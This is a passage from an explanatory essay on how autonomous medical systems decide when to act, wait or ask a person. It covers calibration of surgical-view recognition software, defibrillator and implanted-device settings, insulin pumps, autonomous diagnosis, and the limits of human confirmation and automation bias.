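The standard rule used conformal calibration on all the insufficient videos. For the certified rule, the team ran the Learn-then-Test check separately on all insufficient videos, on the disputed ones, and on those from each of six camera-vendor and country groups. They also checked how often the software confirmed a sufficient video before the raters could see the view. The scan through candidate thresholds stopped as soon as any group failed, so the most difficult group determined the single threshold used for every patient. The software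 therefore doesn't have to detect during an operation whether experts would disagree about the view.

The team set *α* and *δ* to 10%, fixed the code and thresholds before downloading the test labels, and evaluated the 300 test videos once:

| | Standard rule | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| All insufficient videos confirmed, of 238 | 25 (11%) | 7 (3%) |
| Disputed videos confirmed, of 39 | 8 (21%) | 2 (5%) |
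| Other insufficient videos confirmed, of 199 | 17 (9%) | 5 (3%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed too early, of 62 | 7 (11%) | 2 (3%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time, of 62 | 22 (35%) | 6 (10%) |
| Confirmations that were wrong | 25 of 54 | 7 of 15 |

The standard rule came close to its 10% target overall but confirmed eight of the 39 disputed videos, about twice that rate. In five of those eight, most raters had found more than two structures or no clear view of only two. In the other three, the triangle was not clear. With samples this small, eight of 39 is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 37%, and two of 39 doesn't rule out a true rate of 15%.

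Seven of the certified rule's 15 confirmations were still wrong, because the rule limits the share of insufficient videos that it confirms, not the share of its confirmations that are wrong. Since 79% of the test videos were insufficient, a 3% error rate among them was enough to produce the seven wrong confirmations. The team also tried to limit the share of wrong confirmations directly, but on the training videos they couldn't certify any threshold that would keep it at 30% or less.

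A wrong confirmation here means that the view was insufficient, which is much more common than a surgeon or robot having the wrong duct. Even so, the result is discouraging for using such a check to authorise a cut, because the certified rule withheld confirmation from 54 of the 62 good views. In the earlier example of a robot that is 97% sure, stopping had an expected loss of 20, and a second look that rejected 5% of correct ducts reduced it to 5.5. If the second look confirmed right and wrong ducts at the rates this rule confirms good and bad views, the expected loss would be about 19, barely better than stopping.

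### Why a better recogniser can do worse

Xiang and colleagues explain the errors on disputed videos with a model of how the labels arise. In the model, 20 experts could rate each video, and *Q* of them would pass it. A panel of three, picked at random from the 20, supplies the actual label. If ten of the 20 would pass a video, there is a 50% chance that the panel will call it insufficient, and in 79% of those cases one panel member will have dissented. If only two would pass it, the panel will almost certainly call it insufficient, and one member will have dissented in 27% of those cases.

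A good recogniser gives higher scores to videos that more experts would pass. Among the videos labelled insufficient, the highest scores therefore go to those that the most experts would pass, which are often disputed. The average guarantee allows the recogniser to confirm 10% of all insufficient videos, and it confirms the ones with the highest scores.

Applied to the 495 insufficient training videos, the guarantee allows about 50 false confirmations. A useless recogniser would spread them evenly, confirming about 10% of the disputed videos and 10% of the rest. In the fitted model, a perfect recogniser, one that knew *Q* for every video, would confirm about 30% of the disputed videos and 2% of the others. The total stays the same because

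overall rate = *π* × disputed rate + (1 − *π*) × rate for the others,

where *π* is the disputed share, here 27%. If a better network halves the rate for the other videos from 6% to 3%, the disputed rate has to rise from 21% to 29%.

The evidence that errors concentrate on disputed videos is stronger than the evidence that higher accuracy increases this concentration. During development, the three main recognisers each confirmed 17% to 21% of disputed videos under the standard rule. Across 11 recognisers, accuracy and disputed errors rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. In the final test, the less accurate of two recognisers confirmed more disputed videos, 12 against 8. This result doesn't support the trend, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares versions of the same recogniser with different amounts of noise.

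The software may be right about these videos and the three-person panel wrong, and the model partly supports this. A fresh panel would reject 57% of the disputed videos that the standard rule confirms if the recogniser were about as accurate as the team's, but only 39% if it were perfect. At today's accuracy, most of these confirmations are probably mistakes, while those of near-perfect software would mainly match one group of experts' judgment and contradict another's. These percentages depend on the fitted model, because three votes per video aren't enough to determine how all 20 experts would have voted.

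Disagreement among experts also limits how much better software could help under the certified approach. When the rule limits errors on disputed videos, the model predicts that a better recogniser would confirm more of the sufficient ones. But it predicts that even a perfect recogniser would confirm only about 68% of them if errors on disputed videos had to stay within 10%, because software can't learn a clear boundary where experts disagree. Larger panels would show how much of this disagreement is real and how much is due to having only three votes.

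Duct identity is different because there is a fact about where a duct leads. A designer could label calibration cases using cholangiograms and complete dissections instead of votes on a video. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because surgeons can also misread cholangiograms.

Average guarantees can fail even when nobody disputes the labels. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested software that predicted whether lung cancer patients would die within two years and released those it classified as low risk without human review. Of the 123 patients, 28 died. In one version, the software's lists of possible outcomes included the true one 91% of the time, just above the 90% target, but the software released 39% of the patients who died. Because most patients survived, the survivors' scores largely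 determined the threshold.

Li and colleagues then calibrated separate thresholds for patients who died and patients who survived. The share of deaths released without review fell to 1.7%, but the software sent 96% of all patients to a doctor. In the gallbladder study, too, protecting the small group made the software decline nearly every case.

### How many unsafe cases a guarantee needs

Part of that cost comes from having too little data. The best result a threshold can have in a Learn-then-Test check is that none of the *n* unsafe calibration cases pass it. If the true error rate were *α*, this would happen by luck with probability (1 − *α*)ⁿ. Unless

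(1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*,

even a perfect result proves too little, and the method can't approve any threshold. With *δ* = 0.1, the minimum is 22 cases for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. These minimums leave no room for error. If one of the calibration cases passes, the 10% limit needs 38 cases instead of 22.

The cases must be unsafe ones from the group the designer wants to protect. The 135 disputed training videos were enough for limits of 10% and 5% but not 1%. Endoscapes, the smaller public set, has only 20 disputed videos available for development, too few even for a 10% limit. The average guarantee needs fewer cases, at least nine for a 10% limit, but Li and colleagues had only about seven deaths in a typical calibration set.

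Rare anatomy requires a very large number of recordings. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain arterial variant and 71% of videos are insufficient, the share in the SAGES training set. Collecting 22 insufficient videos with the variant would take about 3,100 operations, and collecting 230 would take about 32,500. If the unsafe cases had to be real bile duct injuries, which occur in 0.3% to 0.7% of operations, a 1% limit would require recording roughly 33,000 to 77,000 operations.

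A designer without that many cases has no good option. If the rule must protect the rare group, it never confirms anything for any patient. If it leaves the group out, the average can hide the group's errors. Pooling several variants gives a guarantee only for the pool as a whole, so the error rate for one variant can still be high. The robot could hand over whenever it suspects unusual anatomy, but it would have to recognise the variant during the operation. The SRT-H study discarded specimens with abnormal anatomy, so its recordings could not be used to calibrate or test any of these choices for such patients.

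Small calibration sets are common in surgical robotics. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) uses a conformal method to decide whether a surgeon's instruction is ambiguous enough for the robot to ask for clarification. The method was calibrated on 120 pairs of instructions and images, divided between ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Even all 120 together would be too few to keep the error rate within a 1% limit with 90% assurance. Deciding when to cut would require a larger set, though one this small may be acceptable for deciding when to ask a question.

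### When new patients differ from the calibration cases

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future patients resemble the calibration cases, and Xiang and colleagues' test set did not quite match them. Sufficient videos made up 29% of the training set and 21% of the test set. Disputed videos fell from 27% to 16% of the insufficient ones, so the team had 39 to test instead of the expected 58. A change in these proportions alone would not break the limit for disputed videos, but it can break the overall limit, because the overall error rate depends on those proportions.

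The videos were also not independent. Videos from the same hospital share surgeons and equipment, and the same raters judged many of them, so 135 disputed videos carry less information than 135 unrelated ones. The team trained five versions of the network on overlapping parts of the training data and pooled their scores for calibration. The theory covers this procedure only approximately, and the team acknowledges that no exact guarantee applies to the system as they used it.

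The checks are fairly reassuring. When each vendor or country was left out of calibration in turn, the certified rule confirmed 5% of the disputed videos from the missing groups, compared with 21% for the standard rule. Calibrating each network only on videos it had never seen also gave two errors in 39, or 5%. In the main test, the error rate on one camera vendor's insufficient videos was 14%, which is above the limit, but five errors in 36 could easily be chance.

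Larger changes in the data can do more damage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three hospitals and found that its guarantee failed at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) tested a skin-lesion classifier on smartphone photographs without adapting it. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false diagnoses, fell from 74% to 55% when averaged across four diagnoses. Its calibration worsened, and its confidence was high enough for it to decide alone in fewer cases.

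No surgeon used the gallbladder software, and the study could not measure injuries. The software's rule covers only the 90 seconds before the first clip. A robot that monitored a whole dissection would need calibration on recordings of that length, because more time gives the software more chances to confirm wrongly.

### Declining the doubtful cases

Other medical studies report better results from software that acts on some cases and withholds a prediction on the rest. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a classifier of brain scans withheld only 18 of 1,000 predictions, and 12 of those would have been wrong. Reviewing those 18 is an efficient use of a doctor's time, but the classifier made 34 errors in all, so it still issued 22 wrong predictions.

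In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, deferring the least certain 75% of images of the digestive tract raised accuracy on the rest from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. The software still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept. A robot with the same weakness would get better at approving cystic ducts but would still approve many common bile ducts.

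*Act or Defer* presents StratCP, a method that selects patients for immediate action while controlling the share of selected patients for whom the action is wrong. Xiang and colleagues couldn't certify this kind of error rate at 30%. The results are compatible because any such method can select only cases that the underlying model separates well, and the gallbladder recognisers were poor at separating disputed views from sufficient ones.

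*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to errors of different sizes. Its method can limit either the total expected harm across all the cases where the software acts or the expected harm per such case. A designer of surgical software could use it to count a severed main duct as far worse than a small leak. The per-case limit is closer to what matters to the patient, because software can meet a limit on the total by acting rarely, even if its few actions are dangerous.

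## Devices that already act without asking: defibrillators, insulin pumps and automated diagnosis

A surgical robot can stop before a doubtful cut and leave the patient with a surgeon and no new injury, but a patient in cardiac arrest may die if a defibrillator doesn't deliver a shock. When inaction can do that much harm, weighing the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of not acting lets a device act on much less certainty. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of FDA slides, lists insulin pumps and implanted heart devices as examples of autonomy and warns that such a device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will do when the evidence is uncertain.

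### External defibrillators

Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) are mounted on walls in public places such as train stations and gyms. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device reads the heart's electrical activity and determines whether to shock. It should shock ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump no blood, and very fast ventricular tachycardia, a rhythm that starts in the same chambers. It should not shock a flat line (asystole), which doesn't respond to a shock, or a normal rhythm, which a shock could disrupt.

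*Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* gives the American Heart Association's targets as a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 95%, or above 99% for normal rhythms. The device may therefore miss up to one shockable rhythm in ten, but must shock fewer than one normal rhythm in a hundred. The stricter limit on wrong shocks makes sense because a shock to a healthy heart cannot be undone, whereas the AED can still detect a missed fibrillation later. A missed fibrillation can kill, but after "no shock advised" the rescuer goes back to chest compressions, which keep some blood moving, and the device checks again about two minutes later.

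A defibrillator needs strong evidence before it delivers a shock, but a rescuer should start chest compressions on weak evidence because they are less risky. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor et al., 2025) tells bystanders to assume cardiac arrest if in any doubt and to start compressions, because compressing the chest of someone who didn't need it does little harm.

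Checking again carries a risk here too. Compressions distort the signal, so the rescuer has to pause them for a reliable reading, and *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* notes that these pauses lower the chance of survival. One newer design starts its analysis during compressions and then needs only five seconds of clean signal. In real arrests, according to *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, it reached a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3%. Its specificity for a flat line was only 86.5% when it used just the signal from during compressions. The five-second pause is worthwhile because a device that acted on that noisy reading would have shocked about one flat line in seven.

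The defibrillator's errors clustered in ambiguous rhythms, as the gallbladder software's errors did in the disputed videos. *Automated external defibrillator*, from January 2025, covers 1,600 recordings from children in cardiac arrest. The device missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms. Seven of the misses were among only 12 recordings of fine fibrillation, which has a very weak signal, or rapid ventricular tachycardia. The device wrongly advised a shock for 3 of the 1,515 other rhythms, but for none of the 114 normal ones.

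A semi-automatic AED requires the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automatic one delivers it after a warning. Most rescuers can't read a heart rhythm, so before pressing the button they can usefully confirm only that nobody is touching the patient. Pressing it is therefore not a human check on the diagnosis, although it is easy to mistake for one.

*Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) compared semi-automatic and automatic defibrillators using 236 first-year medical students, a manikin and a training device that gave no current. Without instruction, students took 77.5 seconds to deliver a shock with the semi-automatic model and 85.2 seconds with the automatic one. The automatic model's built-in delay explains only about three seconds of the gap. Students stayed clear of the manikin in 92.4% of semi-automatic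 and 95.8% of automatic trials, a difference of four students. Even after a short lecture, three users of the automatic model never delivered a shock because they looked for a shock button and switched the device off. If a designer removes a confirmation step that people expect, the device has to tell them that the step has been removed.

### Asking the patient

Some patients at temporary risk of a dangerous heart rhythm wear a defibrillator as a vest. When the vest detects such a rhythm, it sounds an alarm, then delivers a shock unless the patient holds down two buttons. A patient who can press the buttons is conscious, so the heart must still be pumping enough blood to the brain. Pressing them takes no medical knowledge and provides evidence that doesn't depend on the electrodes. The vest shocks by default if the patient doesn't respond, because a patient who needs the shock can't.

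*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that 22 of the 781 patients in a European registry used the buttons on their wearable defibrillators to stop 47 shocks. In 24 of those episodes, the device had correctly detected sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the patient was still awake. The other 23 episodes came from the heart's upper chambers.

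A wearable defibrillator can shock a conscious patient unnecessarily if the patient doesn't press the buttons that hold off the shock. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* reports unnecessary shocks in 26 of 6,043 patients (0.4%). In 13 instances, the device had misread the rhythm and the patient hadn't pressed the buttons.

Stopping a dangerous rhythm also does not always save the patient's life. De Sensi and colleagues cite VEST, a randomised trial in which the defibrillator vest gave appropriate shocks to 20 of 1,524 patients. Every shock worked at first, but six of the 20 patients died within 90 days.

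### MADIT-RIT and the value of waiting

An implanted cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) acts without input from a bystander and usually without input from the patient. It tracks the heart rate through a wire in or near the heart. If the rate stays too high for too long, the ICD either shocks the heart or first tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small pulses that can interrupt the rhythm painlessly. Rate is a crude guide because exercise or a disturbance in the upper chambers can drive the heart as fast as some ventricular tachycardias do.

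For years, doctors set ICDs to treat quickly, on the reasonable view that delay could be fatal. MADIT-RIT, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested that view on 1,500 patients who had a high risk of dangerous rhythms but no history of one. The team randomly assigned them to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
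| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Inappropriate therapy means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not come from the heart's lower chambers. Compared with conventional settings, the high-rate and delayed settings both cut inappropriate therapy by about three quarters or more. The high-rate setting also lowered the risk of death by 55% (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%). The delayed setting lowered it by 44%, but the confidence interval just includes no effect. Fainting was not significantly more common with either setting.

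The row for appropriate therapy is the most surprising. Those were genuine ventricular arrhythmias, and the conventional devices treated far more of them, although random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers. Many of the arrhythmias probably stopped on their own before the slower devices would have acted. De Sensi and colleagues describe a later analysis of the trial that supports this explanation. A device can therefore identify a rhythm correctly and still treat it needlessly, so better recognition alone wouldn't prevent all unnecessary treatment.

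Waiting helps here, as it does before a surgical cut, because a few more seconds bring new information. The rhythm may end on its own, which shows that no treatment was necessary, and the case for treatment is stronger if it continues. The delayed setting also shortens the wait as the heart speeds up, because a heart beating 250 times a minute pumps poorly and the patient can't safely wait a minute.

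It is less clear why fewer patients died. Shocks can damage the heart muscle, but most of the inappropriate therapy in the conventional group was pacing, which is much gentler. With only 71 deaths in the trial, the true reduction could be much smaller than 55%. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial, according to Stuart's trade-press article *AHA*.

Other studies found similar benefits, though. De Sensi and colleagues cite PREPARE, an earlier study where slower detection and less aggressive settings cut the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%. In ADVANCE III, longer detection reduced the rate of therapies by 37%. The meta-analysis *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* found 26% lower mortality across four randomised trials, with no sign of more fainting. This pooled estimate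 is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than MADIT-RIT alone.

### What happened to the settings afterwards

In an editorial that Stuart quotes, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic urged doctors to wait for "certainty of detection" before treating. He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias in exchange for fewer deaths overall. An international consensus statement adopted slower settings in 2015, and the European Society of Cardiology (2022) recommends programming ICDs to avoid unnecessary therapy and reduce mortality.

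Some patients were harmed under the 2015 settings. In response, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) revised the settings in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* but kept the general approach. They observed that patients never learn they were spared a needless shock, while doctors document every failure to treat in detail. Anyone who judges an ICD by its incident reports will therefore push it towards treating too much. The group gave trials and large registries more weight than individual cases. They also acknowledged that evidence was lacking for some manufacturers' devices, whose settings they had only approximated from those tested on another company's devices.

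Some of these failures can be fixed. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*, warn that settings that delay treatment may raise the chance of missing fibrillation when the signal at the tip of the wire is weak. They describe a backup algorithm that reads a wider electrical signal from the heart and can trigger treatment when the local one fades. In Japan, Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*, found one patient whose ICD failed to treat a ventricular tachycardia even though the device had not malfunctioned. The patient had started a drug for abnormal rhythms, and the tachycardia was now too slow to reach the device's threshold, which had not been changed.

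Koya and colleagues compared 63 patients on the consensus settings with 63 similar patients on other settings. In the consensus group, 11.1% of patients received therapy of any kind, compared with 33.3% in the other group. The consensus group also had newer treatment and a shorter follow-up, which may account for part of the difference. Inappropriate therapy was about equally common in both groups.

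Many hospitals have not adopted the recommended defibrillator settings. *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, by Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, reports that 68.7% of 1,815 ICDs that European patients received between 2018 and 2022 did not have them. A good default does little if manufacturers or clinics set the device differently.

Changing the settings does not solve every sensing problem. A newer ICD with its wire outside the heart and blood vessels gave inappropriate shocks to 7.1% of patients within a year (*Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, September 2026). The rate was 9.8% in the original trial, before the manufacturer added software to stop the device from counting signals from the upper chambers as extra beats.

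### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time, and too much or too little can kill them. An automated system links a pump to a sensor under the skin that estimates blood glucose every few minutes. Software uses the readings to raise or lower the flow of insulin. The system has to work while the wearer is asleep, when low glucose is most dangerous because the wearer may not notice the symptoms.

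Once insulin is under the skin, neither the pump nor the wearer can remove it, and it keeps lowering glucose for several hours. Sugar or glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, can counteract it, but only if someone is awake to give it. The pump can only withhold the next dose, so it keeps a running total of the insulin still active and subtracts that amount when calculating the next dose.

Withholding insulin is safe for a short time because it raises glucose only slightly, but many hours without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Early automatic pumps therefore limited how long they withheld it. In the ASPIRE In-Home trial, published in 2013, pumps suspended insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell below a threshold and the wearer did not respond. Among 247 patients, the feature produced a 37.5% reduction in a combined measure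 of how low glucose fell at night and for how long, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. Lying on the sensor during sleep can produce a falsely low reading, but the pump then interrupts insulin only briefly.

A falsely high reading is worse, so some systems limit how much insulin they give in response to a high reading. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, gives only 60% of the calculated correction dose, and at most one automatic correction an hour. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the target is 110, and the sensor reads 200 when the true value is 130. A full correction of 1.8 units would bring the person down to 40, which is dangerously low. The reduced dose of about 1.1 units would leave the person at 76, just above 70, the usual threshold for low glucose. If the high reading was correct, the system can give more insulin an hour later.

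When the sensor stops sending readings, the software can't just stop the pump, because the wearer still needs insulin. Control-IQ returns to the basal rate programmed for that person. The Omnipod 5 delivers either that rate or the one its software had been using, whichever is lower. Both systems alert the wearer, who can check their glucose with a finger-prick test and take over dosing. Both fallbacks are less effective than working automation, but a person can rely on them overnight.

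### Diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes also damages the retina, often before the patient notices anything. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member in a primary care clinic photographs both eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

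Sometimes the software can't grade a photograph, perhaps because the pupil is small or a cataract blurs the view. It never counts an unreadable image as a healthy eye, and instead prompts the staff to take new photographs. If those fail too, the staff widen the pupils with eye drops and try again, and they refer a patient whose eyes still can't be graded to a specialist. This follows the earlier sequence of looking again and then asking, but with weeks available instead of minutes.

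The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It produced a result for 96.1%. Roughly one in eight patients with more than mild disease would have received a false all-clear. Damage usually progresses slowly enough for the next yearly screening to catch it, provided the patient returns.

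The company Oxipit sells ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Louis Plesner and colleagues ran it on X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients in 2023. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had caught about 72%. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, about 8% of the whole workload. It also cleared the ten abnormal images it had missed, so one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, a figure hospitals should ask for along with the 99.1%.

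A newer case is a pilot that Utah began in January 2026, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The list excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections, and the software passes doubtful requests to a doctor. A clinician has already chosen the drug, so whether to renew it is a narrower question than whether to start it. Refusing every doubtful request would also do harm, since a patient may run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment.

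Doctors in the pilot review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That limits how many patients an early mistake can affect, but 250 is a small sample for detecting rare errors. If the doctors found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

The table sets these defaults beside the one for a gallbladder robot:

| Device | Time available | Harm of wrong action | Harm of inaction | Default on doubt | Person asked |
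|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External defibrillator | Minutes, with survival falling throughout | A shock may disrupt a working rhythm | Death | No shock; resume compressions and check again | Rescuer, about contact with the patient; nobody if fully automatic |
| Wearable defibrillator | About a minute | Painful shock, possibly a disrupted rhythm | Death | Shock unless the patient responds | Patient |
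| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds to a minute, less at higher heart rates | Pain, distress, possible heart damage | Death | Keep watching; treat if the rhythm persists | Nobody at the time |
| Insulin pump | Minutes for low glucose, hours for high | Seizure, coma or death from low glucose | Ketoacidosis | Cut insulin if glucose is heading low; use a preset or lower rate if the sensor fails | Wearer |
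| Retinal screening | Weeks to months | False all-clear and later loss of sight | Untreated disease | Retake the image, then refer | Eye specialist |
| Normal X-ray reporting | Hours to days | Missed disease | Later report | Leave the image unreported | Radiologist |
| Prescription renewal | Days | Continued use of an unsuitable drug | Gap in treatment | Pass the request on | Doctor |
| Gallbladder robot | Usually minutes | Severed main bile duct | Longer or less complete operation | Hold the cut and look again | Surgeon |

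## Making human confirmation worth having

A gallbladder robot usually has time to ask a surgeon before it cuts, which an implanted defibrillator does not. Asking protects the patient only if the surgeon would notice that the robot had chosen the wrong duct. "Human oversight" can mean any of four jobs, and they need different amounts of time and information:

| Role | Time needed | Information needed |
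|---|---|---|
| Approve each irreversible step | Seconds to minutes, while the robot waits | Evidence for the duct's identity, and what else it could be |
| Supervise with a power to stop | Less than the gap between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm | A continuous view, and the robot's next movement |
| Take over on request | Long enough to understand the situation and reach the controls | Why the robot stopped, what it has clipped or cut, and what its instruments are holding |
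| Review afterwards | Hours or days | The recording, the robot's label and confidence, and the person's answer |

The surgeon in Yee and colleagues' rabbit experiment did the first three of these by starting the cutting phase with a keypress, watching each run, and finishing the fourth operation by hand.

Scissors can close in less than a second, so a supervisor can't stop a cut halfway. Supervision suits slower errors, such as dissection that drifts towards the common bile duct. The robot has to wait for approval before cutting, and that approval has to be a real check on whether the cut is safe.

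### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose the robot picks the wrong duct in 2% of operations and the surgeon misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of operations end in a wrong cut. Now suppose the common bile duct has been pulled into line with the gallbladder, so the same view misleads both the robot and the surgeon, and the surgeon misses 70% of the robot's errors. The surgeon's check then catches 30% of the errors instead of 90%, and the rate of wrong cuts rises to 0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4%.

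The number that matters is the share of the *robot's* errors that the person approves. A surgeon's overall error rate says little about it. Compare two people who might check the robot's choice in 1,000 operations, 20 of which have the wrong duct:

| | Experienced surgeon, same camera view | Less experienced colleague, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ducts judged wrongly, of 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
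| Wrong ducts approved, of 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Right ducts rejected, of 980 | 6 | 98 |
| Average loss per operation | 14.2 | 4.3 |

The last row uses the earlier invented losses of 1,000 for a wrong cut and 20 for stopping, and leaves out any loss from asking. Without a check, the loss would be 20. The colleague is wrong five times as often as the experienced surgeon, but few of the colleague's mistakes fall on the same patients as the robot's. Even if the experienced surgeon halved their error rate, to 10 ducts in 1,000, all ten could be among the 20 the robot gets wrong.

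A cholangiogram could serve as separate evidence if the colleague reads it before hearing which duct it is supposed to show. Many surgeons in Way and colleagues' series had already decided which duct they were looking at when they read theirs.

People and software tend to fail on the same cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which did not use medical tasks, software passed people the 122 questions it was least sure of. On the 76 that the software got wrong, people working without help were right only 19.3% of the time. A robot that asks for help when it is unsure will also pass on the cases that people find hard. A yes-or-no check is a little more forgiving of human error, because a person who names a different wrong structure still disagrees with the robot, which is enough to hold the cut.

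### Surgeons who record a view they did not have

Surgeons already confirm the critical view of safety to themselves before cutting, and many record it in the operative note. Nijssen, Schreinemakers and colleagues (2015), in *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, compared those notes with video at a Dutch teaching hospital. The videos covered 65 operations that led to complications, ranging from wound infection to bile duct injury, and 75 that did not.

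| | View achieved, according to the note | View achieved, according to the video |
|---|---|---|
| 65 operations with complications | 80% | 10.8% |
| 75 operations without | 97.3% | 72% |

In the first group, at least 45 of the 52 notes that reported the view were wrong. In eleven of the videos, the operation injured a bile duct. The notes reported the view in 73% of these, but the reviewers found it in none.

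Nijssen and colleagues could not tell whether the surgeons believed they had the view or wrote the sentence out of habit. Both possibilities are a concern for a robot's designer. A surgeon who wrongly believed they had the view would sincerely approve an unsafe cut, and one who wrote the sentence out of habit would press a confirmation button the same way. The exact percentages are uncertain because about a third of the complicated operations had no usable video and the reviewers knew the purpose of the study, but neither limitation is enough to explain the gap between the notes and the videos.

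Some surgeons may also misunderstand the question they are asked to confirm. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* combined 169 videos from Sichuan, China, with a questionnaire. Of the 105 surgeons who gave valid answers, 81% understood the basic idea of the critical view, but only five could state all three conditions correctly. Asking the other 100 "Do you have the critical view?" would have been of little use.

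### What happens when the machine answers first

A robot that asks "Is this the cystic duct?" reveals its own answer, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Forty-four doctors in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI.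 Half of the affected group's cases had sound advice and some doctors never looked at the suggestions, so the loss among those who did read a wrong one was probably well above 14 points.

An earlier experiment with mammograms separates the effect of skill from the effect of being misled. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 images alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

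| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups differ by fewer than three points when the advice is good and by about 26 when it is bad, so a test of these readers with reliable software would have revealed almost nothing about who could catch its errors. Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, which makes the 70% in the worked example look realistic. The comparison includes no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of those images the radiologists would have misread anyway.

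Studies of this kind can overstate over-reliance on AI if their answer key is wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people read medical images with AI help. By the dataset's original labels, they wrongly followed the AI in 15.6% of readings. The figure was 7.8% when independent radiologists supplied the answers and the researchers kept only the 27 clear images out of 50. Some of the apparent over-reliance was agreement with an AI that was right. In every remaining case, the AI had missed a real abnormality and the person agreed that nothing was there. This doesn't prove that people are better at catching false marks, because the new labels turned several of the AI's apparent false alarms into correct findings. But it is a reason for caution about the condition that only two structures enter the gallbladder, because confirming it depends on nobody having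 overlooked a third.

### Watching with a finger on the stop button

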